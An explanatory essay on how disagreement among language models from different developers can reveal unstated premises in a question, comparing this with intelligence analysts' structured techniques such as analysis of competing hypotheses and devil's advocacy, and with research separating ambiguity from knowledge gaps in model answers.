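# Using disagreement between independently trained language models to surface hidden assumptions

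## What is a hidden assumption, and how might disagreement between models reveal it?

A hidden assumption is an unstated premise that the answer to a question depends on. People often leave such premises out, usually without harm, because the listener shares enough background to fill them in. A language model also has to fill them in, often with far less background. When models from different developers answer the same question differently, one possible reason is that they assumed different premises. Their disagreement might then help a user find the premise the question left out.

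The question "Who is the highest paid football player?" doesn't specify which sport "football" means. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, put it to three models on 21 May 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, at around €200 million a year each. Google's Gemini named Joe Burrow, the Cincinnati Bengals quarterback, at $55 million. Each answer is right for its own sport, but neither reply mentioned that "football" has another meaning.

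### Kinds of hidden assumption

A word with two meanings is the easiest case to spot, but a question can also leave something out when every word is clear. "Who was the president?" needs a year, and "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" needs a country, since the American and British air dates differ. Both examples come from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), which sorts ambiguous questions by what they leave out. Similarly, a question about a safe dose of paracetamol needs to specify who will take it, since the dose differs for adults and toddlers.

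A choice of measure is harder to notice, because a question such as "Which is the largest city in the world?" looks complete. *This "megacity" has overtaken Tokyo to become the world's largest city* (Axios, 2025) reports that the United Nations' 2018 ranking put Tokyo first and Jakarta 33rd. In the next edition, of November 2025, Jakarta led with nearly 42 million people, and Tokyo had 33 million. Jakarta's rise of 32 places in seven years is too large to be explained by growth alone. The United Nations (2025) had also changed its method, using for the first time the Degree of Urbanization, which classifies settlements in every country as cities, towns or rural areas by the same criteria. A model that answers "Tokyo" may be relying on another definition of a city, or it may have learned from older text.

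Some questions take for granted something that may be false. Philosophers call this a presupposition, and their stock example is "The King of France is bald", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that the sentence is false, because it contains the false claim that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that it can be neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the definition that grew out of his reply, which is that one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. The question "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" presupposes a knave, some tarts and a theft, and answering "no" doesn't challenge any of them. When a question's presupposition is false, no interpretation of the question fixes the problem, and the right reply is to reject the presupposition.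 Robert Stalnaker later attributed presuppositions to speakers rather than sentences, based on what a speaker expects to be common ground. A model and a stranger may have little common ground.

A request can also leave open how to weigh conflicting values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift gadgets, with no moral lesson. A model can follow the creative brief or temper it, and the user has not said what to do when the values behind those choices conflict. The team collected over 300,000 requests designed to force such trade-offs and scored the replies of twelve models from 0 to 6 on how far each favoured a given value. At least one pair of models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, though little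 can be inferred from this about everyday use because the requests were designed to force a trade-off. The values a model favoured often varied by developer. Anthropic's Claude models put ethical responsibility first, Gemini stressed emotional depth, and the models from OpenAI and xAI leaned towards efficiency.

One question can have several of these gaps at once. The football question leaves open the sport, the year, and whether pay includes endorsements. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure this as *k*, the number of missing facts needed together to fix the answer. Models tend to underestimate *k*. On logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Finding one premise therefore doesn't guarantee that the question is complete.

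### Why a model answers without stating its reading

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and the training program adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. They first train it on example conversations. Then people or other models compare candidate replies, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely.

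Pretraining does little to teach a model to ask for clarification. American sports pages seldom explain which sport "football" refers to, so a likely continuation assumes the same meaning without stating it. Post-training may strengthen this tendency. Raters usually judge a single reply, and Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that they prefer a complete but presumptuous answer to a clarifying question whose benefit only comes one turn later.

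That explanation is a conjecture, but the behaviour is well documented. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from real queries to a commercial assistant, so that a request to summarize an article in five bullet points on its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%; otherwise, the models simply answered. More elaborate systems do much the same. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined three research agents, which search for sources and write reports, and warns that such agents may return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question than the user intended, usually with no signal that anything was missing.

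This could be inability or habit. In 2023 inability looked plausible. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 spell out the separate meanings of ambiguous sentences, and crowdworkers accepted only 32% of its attempts, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. Newer results point towards habit, though less clearly than the researchers suggest. In Su and Cardie's tests, GPT-4o correctly labelled 80% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous when told to judge them, but asked for clarification on only about 0.5% when told to answer them. However, it also labelled some 62% of clear questions as ambiguous, so it distinguished the two poorly. Similarly, Zhang, Bao and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging questions raised one model's rate of asking from 2% to 47% on the vaguest queries, but also from under 2% to 43% on complete ones.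 The prompt made the model readier to ask without making it much better at telling when to. Dedicated training improved both, with the model asking on 91% of the vaguest queries and 5% of complete ones.

For now, a user will usually get an answer that rests on one unstated reading. Whether another model would default to the same reading depends partly on how separately the two were made. Models count as independently trained when different developers produced them in separate runs, so two models from one company do not qualify. Of the twelve models in the value study, ten came from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Each developer selects and filters its own text, runs its own training, and collects its own feedback under its own guidelines, and any of these can change the default reading. The errors of independently trained models may still be correlated, because developers draw on much of the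 same public text and use similar methods.

### From a split to a missing premise

Here, a panel is a set of models that each receive the same question separately, and a split is a result in which their answers differ in substance. Differences in wording or units do not count. For example, one dataset that Zhang, Knox and Choi used lists the weight of a 2004 Chevrolet Cavalier in both kilograms and pounds, and those are the same answer. The proposal is an inference in four steps.

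1. The question leaves open a premise on which its answer depends.
2. Each model fills in the premise without saying so.
3. The models fill it in differently, because their training differed.
4. Their answers differ, so a split is a reason to go back and look for the premise.

The first three steps describe a cause and the split is its effect, which means that the user has to reason backwards, and other causes can produce the same effect. How much a split should count can be put exactly. The odds that a question has a hidden premise, once a panel has split on it, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

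P(split | hidden premise) / P(split | no hidden premise).

If panels of models split as often on complete questions as on incomplete ones, a split is no evidence that a question is incomplete. Learning that a question lacks some information also tells us little, because many questions do. Zhang, Bao and colleagues judged that over half of a sample of 5,000 real queries lacked critical information. A split is more useful if it draws attention to missing information that would change the answer, and if the differing answers help identify what is missing. For example, if one model names a quarterback and another names a striker, the question may have left out which kind of football it was about.

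It also helps to be strict about what counts as finding the premise. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid clarification as one that leaves exactly one answer, which must be among those the original question allowed. The paper uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which could mean the 1967 film, with Sterling Holloway, or the 2016 film, with Scarlett Johansson. Adding "in the 1967 film" is a valid clarification. Asking who voiced Mowgli in 1967 is not, because its one answer isn't among those the original question allowed.

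Inferring a hidden assumption from disagreement can fail in two ways. The first is that models can disagree without a hidden assumption causing it. In the football example, the third model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, took the question to be about soccer, as GPT-4 did, but named Kylian Mbappé, at about €72 million, instead of Ronaldo. The years they gave, 2023 for Claude and 2024 for GPT-4, don't seem to explain the difference, because Ronaldo had already joined his Saudi club by January 2023. Stale information is the more likely cause. Error is only one of several ordinary reasons for models to disagree.

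The second failure occurs when a question has a hidden premise but the models don't disagree. Tang and colleagues distinguish the answers a question allows, which they call world ambiguity, from the answers a particular model can reach, which they call model ambiguity. Two models that each know a different Jungle Book film will disagree, but two that know only the 2016 film will both answer Johansson. Their agreement gives no sign that the 1967 film has a different answer. In Tang and colleagues' tests, larger models reached more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of reaching them all.

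Models that know both readings may also fail to split, because they may favour the same one. Suppose a question has two readings and three models each independently take the more popular one 95% of the time. All three take it with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, and the panel splits on roughly one attempt in seven. If each model were equally likely to take either reading, the panel would split three times in four, though the question would be just as incomplete. The shared default may even be a good guess. Huang and colleagues note that on one medical benchmark, a mid-sized model picks the correct answer in roughly 60–70% of cases from the incomplete opening information alone. So neither agreement nor a correct answer proves that the question was complete. How much disagreement can reveal depends heavily on how often separately trained models share a default or a mistake.

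### Looking for a premise instead of taking a vote

The more familiar way to use several models is majority voting, which takes the most common answer and treats disagreement as noise. This works well when a question has one right answer. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 90% of the time.

The same procedure works badly on the football question. Two of the three models chose soccer, so a vote on the sport removes the National Football League, and a user who meant that league gets a confident answer about Saudi clubs. A vote on the player has no clear winner.

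Zhang, Knox and Choi make a related objection to the way developers combine human ratings into one majority label, which favours replies that suit the majority's reading. They instead keep each rater's reading and score a reply by the share of raters who end up with the answer they wanted. If two readings are equally common, a direct answer can score at most 0.5, while a good clarifying question can score 1 because each rater then gets the right answer for their own reading.

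One project can use both approaches. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues treated disagreement among their twelve models as a sign that a developer's written rules might be unclear. To decide whether a particular reply broke those rules, they had three models judge it and took the majority verdict. Because they had kept the individual verdicts, they could then review the cases where the judges disagreed, and they found that the judges often interpreted the same rule differently. A system that reports only the majority answer discards the minority reply, which in the football example was the only sign of the second sport.

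## What does research on structured analytic techniques say about exposing assumptions?

Intelligence analysts were looking for unstated premises long before language models existed. They answer questions about other countries' plans from incomplete and sometimes deceptive reports, and they fill the gaps with beliefs about how those countries behave. A structured analytic technique is a fixed procedure for making such reasoning explicit and open to challenge. Several of these techniques directly target hidden assumptions, and one, in which separate teams work on the same evidence, is much like a panel of models. There is much less evidence that these techniques work than their wide use suggests.

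### Why intelligence services adopted them

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook of twelve structured analytic techniques that the US government issued in March 2009, begins its case for them with past assumptions that went unchallenged until events disproved them. In 1941 analysts assumed that Japan would avoid all-out war, and in 1950 that China would not send troops across the Yalu River into Korea. In 1973 they assumed that the Arab states were too poorly coordinated to launch a surprise attack on Israel.

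After the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, proposed a formal devil's advocate to challenge the agencies' assessments. Marchio, in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis After the Arab-Israeli War*, traces the name to an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century to vet candidates for sainthood. Colby's initiative failed, and structured techniques remained optional for decades.

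That changed after two larger failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme around the end of 1998, but Saddam Hussein had ordered the destruction of his banned weapons in 1991. The estimate rested partly on a long-standing belief that the regime would never give up such weapons. The Senate's intelligence committee, quoted by RAND, found that most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. In 2004 Congress made structured techniques mandatory, and Britain and other countries brought in similar reforms.

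The question an analyst receives can also contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA handbook, gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly stated question because it presupposes that the weapons exist, as the question about the knave presupposes a theft. Another example is whether Taiwan's government will collapse "when" China launches rockets, which takes the launch for granted. The primer recommends rewording the question, reversing it, broadening and narrowing it, and repeatedly asking why anyone wants to know. With practice this takes five to ten minutes. This is the closest parallel in the intelligence literature to the problem of an incomplete prompt. The better-known techniques start later, once analysts already have an answer or a set of candidate answers.

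### Four techniques, step by step

The *key assumptions check* is the structured analytic technique that most directly exposes assumptions. Analysts first write down their current judgement where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgement to hold. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true, whether it would hold under all conditions, and whether it was once true but no longer is. Finally, they remove the premises that the judgement doesn't need and note what information would undermine the rest.

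The handbook's example is the 2002 sniper case in the Washington area. Investigators began by looking for a white man with military training who was acting alone and driving a white van. The online guide *Key Assumptions Check* shows how a check would have broken this description into parts and rated each one. It was highly likely that the sniper was male. A credible witness had reported the van, but the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice, in a blue Chevrolet Caprice. The example was easy to construct because the outcome of the case was already known. It also uses premises that investigators had already stated. In the second step of a real check, analysts have to think of the premises themselves, which is harder, and the procedure gives them little help with that.

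*Analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), developed by CIA veteran Richards Heuer, is a method for comparing explanations. Analysts list all the hypotheses and relevant evidence they can think of, and put them in a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows. They work along each row, rating how well the item fits each hypothesis, and remove evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well because it can't help to choose between them. They then count the inconsistent items in each column, and the hypothesis with the fewest ranks first. Finally, they check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items turned out to be wrong, and list future events that would confirm or undermine it.

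On the football question, for example, GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Claude 3 Sonnet named Kylian Mbappé. The models may have taken the question to be about different sports, they may have answered for different years, or Claude may have relied on outdated information. In the matrix, C means consistent, I means inconsistent and N means neutral.

| Evidence | Different sports | Different years | Stale information |
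|---|---|---|---|
| Both players play soccer | I | N | N |
| Claude gave a figure for 2023, GPT-4 for 2024 | N | C | N |
| Ronaldo had joined his Saudi club by January 2023 | N | I | C |
| **Inconsistent items** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

Stale information ranks first among the explanations because nothing counts against it. But the matrix covers only the explanations someone thought to include. A fourth explanation, that the models counted different kinds of pay, could not have ranked first because it has no column.

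The counting rule is also odd because it ignores supporting evidence. Suppose analysts rate how well each item of evidence fits a hypothesis, from −2 to 2. One hypothesis fits four items strongly (2 each) and conflicts strongly with a fifth (−2). A second hypothesis fits one item weakly (1), conflicts weakly with one (−1) and is neutral on the rest. Only the negative ratings count, so the totals are −2 and −1, and the second hypothesis ranks as more likely although almost nothing supports it. The rule resembles Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. That idea suits universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, but a single observation seldom conclusively refutes a claim about what one government is doing now.

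In *devil's advocacy*, one analyst or a small group builds the best possible case against a view that most colleagues hold. According to the guide *Devil's Advocacy*, the advocate sets out the main judgement with its assumptions and evidence, picks the assumptions that look weakest, and searches the record for gaps, doubtful reports and possible deception. The advocate then makes a full, serious case for a contrary conclusion. Colleagues may end up more confident in the original view, aware of points that need more work, or persuaded that the view has serious flaws.

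*Team A/Team B* is for cases where analysts already hold two strong and competing views. Each team works separately on the same evidence, builds the best case for its position, and sets out its key assumptions and reasoning. The teams then present their cases to each other and to colleagues who act as a jury. The name comes from a 1976 exercise in which the CIA's analysts and a group of outside experts, called Team B, made competing assessments of Soviet military strength and intentions. Many of Team B's more alarming estimates later proved wrong. A second team can therefore expose the first team's assumptions even if its own conclusions are wrong.

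### What the tests found

ACH has had the most careful testing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly split 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organization into two groups. One group had half a day of ACH training and then had to use the technique. The other group used whatever approach it liked and was trained afterwards. Most of the analysts were fairly new to the job, and their average experience was 14 months.

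The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was, 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Combining these figures, with the 12 facts treated as independent, made the Conda tribe the most likely at 46%, although the Dengo were the largest tribe. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group.

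One reason may be that the analysts didn't follow the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires, and most of the others added up the evidence for and against. That was arguably an improvement, since it kept information that the official rule discards. In the written notes, the final conclusion matched the preceding work in 16 of 25 cases with ACH, and in all 16 cases without it that Dhami and colleagues could check. ACH users were also less likely to consider the sizes of the tribes (three did, compared with 13 non-users), a step that the technique doesn't include.

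A result more relevant to exposing assumptions is that fifteen of the ACH users checked how their conclusion would change under different assumptions, while only one of the other 25 analysts did. Only the trained group had instructions to run this check, so the gap shows little more than that analysts will often examine assumptions when told to, but this is still a benefit that the accuracy figures don't measure. The task also named all four tribes and supplied all the relevant facts, so analysts didn't have to think of other possibilities, which is the stage at which a hidden premise would usually matter.

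After the exercise, the same analysts estimated the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. He could belong to only one, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The total averaged 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. The average error per tribe was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. Either difference could be due to chance, but neither favours ACH. The ACH users were much better at judging which facts were useful (their judgements had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 in the control group), but analysts who judged usefulness better were hardly any more accurate in their estimates.

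Two corrections that took no training improved accuracy more. The first moved each analyst's numbers to the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, estimates of 20, 30, 40 and 30 became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected numbers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Most of this second improvement came from the first few analysts. Groups of two did better than individuals and groups of three did better than pairs, but adding one more analyst after that never made a significant difference. Combining a few estimates is a good way to improve accuracy but, like a majority vote, it hides the disagreement that could point to a premise.

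The key assumptions check has had almost no direct testing. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) comes closest to an evaluation. It reviewed 63 reports: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council, and 20 from a mix of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Only 18 explicitly used a structured technique. One CIA report relied largely on an assumptions check. It listed four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, assessed the evidence for each, and described what would follow if any of them was false. The reviewers thought this was effective, and that a Council report that relied on one debatable assumption would have benefited from the same check.

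These are expert opinions about a handful of documents. The reviewers knew which reports used a technique, did not check whether the conclusions proved accurate, and could not tell what the same analysts would have written without it. Analysts who choose to run an assumptions check may simply be more careful than those who don't. The review found that reports using structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, but this was nearly guaranteed because several of those techniques consist of writing down alternative outcomes. Artner and colleagues presented the work as a pilot and concluded that there was little or no evidence on whether any particular technique corrects the error it is meant to correct.

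In a small 2015 experiment described by Dhami and colleagues, Murukannaiah and co-workers trained 20 students to use one of two software tools. One implemented ordinary analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and the other also prompted users for the premises behind each conclusion and for critical questions about the argument. Students with the second tool made their assumptions more explicit. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the tool prompted them to do so. It remains unclear whether they found the premises that mattered or reached better conclusions.

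### Why the reviews conflict

In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on twelve core techniques and found support for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. A 2023 review found support only for brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The experiment with the 50 UK analysts, published between the two reviews, probably explains part of the difference, because it tested ACH on working analysts and checked their answers against a correct one.

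The earlier studies instead mostly measured whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In a study of 24 people, ACH reduced this bias among those with no experience of intelligence work but not among the experienced, who had shown less of it to begin with. A reviewer can count this as support for ACH if the criterion is reduced bias, but not if it is whether professional analysts reach better answers. Samples this small also leave a lot to the reviewer's judgement. The evidence on devil's advocacy is no more settled. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it failed to make people really re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the view being challenged.

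In 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued more broadly that the techniques treat bias as if it ran in only one direction. For example, training warns analysts about overconfidence, but no one checks whether the warnings make them underconfident. They also doubted that splitting a problem into many small judgements makes the result more reliable. Each cell of an ACH matrix requires the analyst to decide what "consistent" means. One analyst may take it as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and another as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. More cells leave more room for such differences. The inconsistent scoring in the UK experiment fits this second criticism.

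The first worry also applies to any search for hidden assumptions. People can miss a premise that matters or list dozens that don't, and a technique that rewards finding more premises may reduce the misses but lengthen the list of irrelevant ones. There was a similar trade-off when a prompt encouraged a language model to ask for clarification, because the model also began asking about requests that were already complete.

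In an online discussion in 2010, Heuer questioned whether ACH needed experiments at all, since common sense suggests that starting with several hypotheses is better than starting with one. Common sense is a weak defence of a procedure designed to stop people trusting their first impressions. Heuer added that he would be inclined to ignore a test that did not reproduce how the agencies use the method. This objection is stronger, because real problems come with unreliable sources and no list of possible answers, and a neat puzzle leaves out much of what the techniques are for. Dhami and colleagues answer that if ACH doesn't help when everything is clear, they see no reason to expect it to help when things are unclear. That is a fair answer about weighing evidence, but it is less convincing about thinking of possibilities, because their puzzle supplied them all.

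Others reply that accuracy is the wrong standard. They argue that intelligence should help officials prepare for several outcomes, and that a structured technique lets readers see the reasoning and substitute their own assumptions. If so, the techniques should at least make assumptions easier to see. Researchers could measure whether they do, but hardly any have.

### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

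In devil's advocacy, someone argues a view they may not hold. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether sincerity matters in experiments published in 2001. They compared groups that heard from a person who held a minority view with groups that heard from someone assigned to argue it. Sincere dissenters led people to produce more and better solutions than any of three versions of the assigned role did. Assigned dissent could also backfire, because listeners responded by thinking of more arguments for the view they already held.

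A likely explanation is that an audience can dismiss a role-player's objections as part of the exercise, whereas a colleague who really disagrees makes people wonder what that colleague has seen or assumed. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), whose author spent years studying business groups, juries and Supreme Court justices, also recommends debate with a genuine dissenter. The essay notes that many people value dissent almost entirely for the chance that the dissenter is right. That view is too narrow when the goal is to find a hidden premise, since a wrong answer can still reveal a different reading of the question.

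Management researchers have compared dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy as ways to challenge a plan's assumptions. In *dialectical inquiry*, one side presents a plan and its assumptions, and the other builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The two sides then debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep. In *devil's advocacy*, a critic challenges the first plan without having to offer another. Richard Cosier argued that criticism alone might be enough for people to examine their assumptions, because although field studies supported dialectical inquiry, other results suggested that devil's advocacy was better.

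In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared groups using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or simple consensus. Unusually, they had the quality of the groups' assumptions rated as well as their recommendations. Both kinds of structured conflict led to better assumptions and recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Members of the consensus groups were happier with the process and readier to accept the result, which may be one reason organizations don't use structured conflict more.

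Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found clearer support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry when each was compared with a single expert's unchallenged recommendation. This finding and the 1986 result can both hold because they concern different outcomes. Criticism may be enough to improve a decision, while working out a rival position may be a better way to discover the assumptions behind the first. The 1986 study is the most relevant in this literature to a panel of models because it measured the assumptions themselves. But it is a single laboratory study, and its groups had to state their assumptions, which a panel of models does only if the user asks.

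### How a panel of models compares

Language models can carry out some of these procedures. In 2025 the security analyst Scott Roberts built a tool that ran a key assumptions check with GPT-4, and he tried it on a finished report about North Korean IT workers. The model could not process the whole report at once, so the tool split the report into sections, had the model list the assumptions in each, and merged the lists. This produced about 30 assumptions of what Roberts called "varying quality". The model often listed a claim as an assumption even though another part of the report gave evidence for it.

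Newer models can read much longer documents, so that fault may be easy to fix. The length of the list is a harder problem, because a reader with 30 candidate assumptions still has to find the few that matter. Roberts didn't compare the 30 with a human analyst's list or establish which of them would change the report's conclusions. A panel, by contrast, shows that at least two answers are possible but doesn't list any assumptions.

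That makes a panel a poor substitute for the key assumptions check, though it may help with the step analysts find hardest. Someone who has always taken "football" to mean soccer is unlikely to list that as a premise, but seeing a quarterback among the answers could prompt them to. The panel's answers might also suggest a hypothesis that the analyst had left out of an ACH matrix, but the analyst would still have to work out why the answers differ.

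A panel also differs from a devil's advocate. A model told to argue against an answer will object whether or not the question is incomplete, so its objections reveal little about the question. Models that disagree after separately answering the same neutral question were not told to disagree. In that respect their disagreement is closer to sincere dissent, although a model's answer need not reflect a belief the way a colleague's does. Nemeth's experiments studied people listening to other people, so a separate experiment would have to test whether users think harder about unprompted disagreement between models than about objections they requested.

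Team A/Team B is the technique closest to comparing models, since both rely on separate work from the same starting point. Separation alone may not help much if the members think alike. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine three-person student groups using a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger where members had started with similar beliefs, though the sample is too small to settle the matter. Intelligence managers can choose teams that already disagree, whereas a user who picks three models from different developers doesn't know beforehand whether they will interpret the question differently. The teams also have to state their key assumptions for the debate, but a model that receives only the question will usually return only an answer, and the user has to infer the assumption from it.

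## Why do different models give different answers to the same question?

Two models may disagree because the question has a hidden premise, but also because of chance, ignorance, arithmetic errors, or the priorities and rules that developers train into their models. A user can narrow down the cause by asking each model the question several times, then comparing its answers with each other and with those of other models. Together, these comparisons rule out more explanations than either does alone, but they often can't show whether a model read the question differently or keeps making the same mistake.

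### Six causes and the patterns they leave

Answers can differ by chance alone. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the software always takes the most probable piece (greedy decoding), the model normally gives the same answer each time, but if it draws at random according to the probabilities, the answer can change. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in Hanna-Barbera's cartoons of *The Addams Family*. With greedy decoding the model always named John Astin, the answer their dataset counts as correct, but with random draws it sometimes named Ted Cassidy. The question also has a hidden premise, that only one actor voiced Gomez, when Hanna-Barbera made two such series, in 1973 and 1992,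 with different actors in the role. If chance is the only reason two models differ, repeating the question should produce both answers from both models.

A model that lacks a fact may guess, giving different answers on different attempts, or it may give the same wrong answer every time. Gemma consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first movie, while the dataset's answer is *The Kentuckian*. Taparia and colleagues point out that this could be a gap in the model's knowledge or a matter of interpretation, since "first movie" could mean his first credited role or his first appearance on screen. Across a panel, the models that learned the fact should agree, and the rest should give different answers unless they learned the same mistake.

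A model often makes reasoning errors at different steps on different attempts. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, collected ten answers from one model to a question about the acidity of a mixture. In two answers the model confused moles with concentration, in two it misidentified the reagent that would run out first, and in others it made arithmetic errors. But a model can also repeat the same error. On grade-school mathematics problems, Taparia and colleagues found that variation in a model's answers hardly predicted which were wrong, and they suspect that the model confidently followed the same faulty reasoning.

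When different readings cause the disagreement, each answer should be right for its own reading. One model may settle on the same reading every time, or its repeated answers may fall into a few groups, one for each reading. On the football question, the readings differed between models, so one gave a quarterback and the others gave soccer players.

Models that agree on the facts and on what the user wants to know can still recommend different things because they weigh values differently. Each model should lean the same way when asked repeatedly, and the difference should recur on other questions that involve the same conflict between values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that such preferences varied by developer. A developer's policy on a topic such as medical advice should produce an even more regular pattern, with one company's models refusing or adding the same warning on nearly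 every attempt while another's simply answer. These patterns are mostly inferred from how developers train models, since experiments on the sources of disagreement have concentrated on questions of fact.

| Cause | One model, asked repeatedly | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Answers vary | The same mix of answers appears in each model |
| Missing knowledge | Varied guesses, or one repeated mistake | Models with the fact agree, and the others scatter or share a mistake |
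| Faulty reasoning | Usually different slips, sometimes the same one | The working starts from the same point and diverges at a later step |
| Different readings | One stable answer, or a few groups of answers | Each answer is right for its own reading |
| Value weightings | A stable preference | Same facts, different recommendations |
| Developers' policies | A regular refusal or warning | Differences follow the developer |

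Repeating a question is a good way to check whether a model's answer is due to chance, but a poor way to find a hidden assumption. A model that has a fact wrong and a model that has interpreted the question unusually without saying so can each give one answer ten times out of ten. To tell them apart, someone has to ask whether the odd answer would be correct under some reasonable reading of the question.

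### Doubt about the question and doubt about the answer

People can be unsure what a question means, or they can understand it and not know the answer. Someone who hears the football question may wonder which sport it concerns. Once they know it's soccer, they may still not know what Ronaldo earns. Only the person asking can say which sport they meant, but a reference source can show what Ronaldo earns.

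Statisticians distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which would remain however much one learned, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Researchers who study language models use "aleatoric" in conflicting ways. Nan and colleagues apply it to ambiguity in the question. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) applies it to variation in a model's own answers. A model that names Ronaldo every time has no aleatoric uncertainty in this second sense, even though the football question is very ambiguous. A low score on a measure of variation therefore doesn't mean that the question was clear.

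Taparia and colleagues tried to measure each source of disagreement separately by changing one thing at a time. They used five rewordings of a question to measure ambiguity, five slightly retrained copies of the model to measure gaps in knowledge, and five random draws to measure chance. They then checked how well each score predicted wrong answers using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.76 for the rewordings, 0.64 for the random draws, and 0.50 for the retrained copies. The copies may have predicted wrong answers poorly because they all came from one model and had the same gaps.

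The rewording test can miss hidden premises because each rewording must keep the original meaning. Every version of the football question therefore still leaves out the sport. If a model always assumes the sport is soccer, its answers won't change and the question will appear unambiguous.

Nan and colleagues leave the question as it is and look for the cause in the answers. They take ten answers from one model and calculate the entropy of the result,

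U = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where P(v) is the share of the ten answers that give answer v. The score is zero if all ten agree and rises as they spread out. When it exceeds a threshold, a second model reads the question and the ten answers, and attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. The prompt presents the answers as those of a man called Tom, because earlier research suggests that models reason better about other people's answers than about their own.

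Two examples show the kinds of answers the second model receives. When the first model was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office in July. The model had the relevant facts, and its answers differed because "in 1920" was ambiguous. On a question about the energy changes in a flashlight, five answers started from electrical energy and five from chemical energy, because the model lacked firm knowledge that a battery stores chemical energy.

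No one has a list of the true causes to check such labels against, so Nan and colleagues tested them indirectly. They clarified each question and asked it again, reasoning that this should help most when ambiguity was the cause. On ambiguous trivia questions, the entropy of Llama 3 8B's answers fell by 37% where the label was ambiguity, 24% where it was a knowledge gap and 28% where it was both. For GPT-3.5, the falls were 42%, 30% and 32%. The labels ranked the same way on elementary science questions, though for GPT-3.5 the falls for ambiguity and knowledge gaps differed by only four percentage points.

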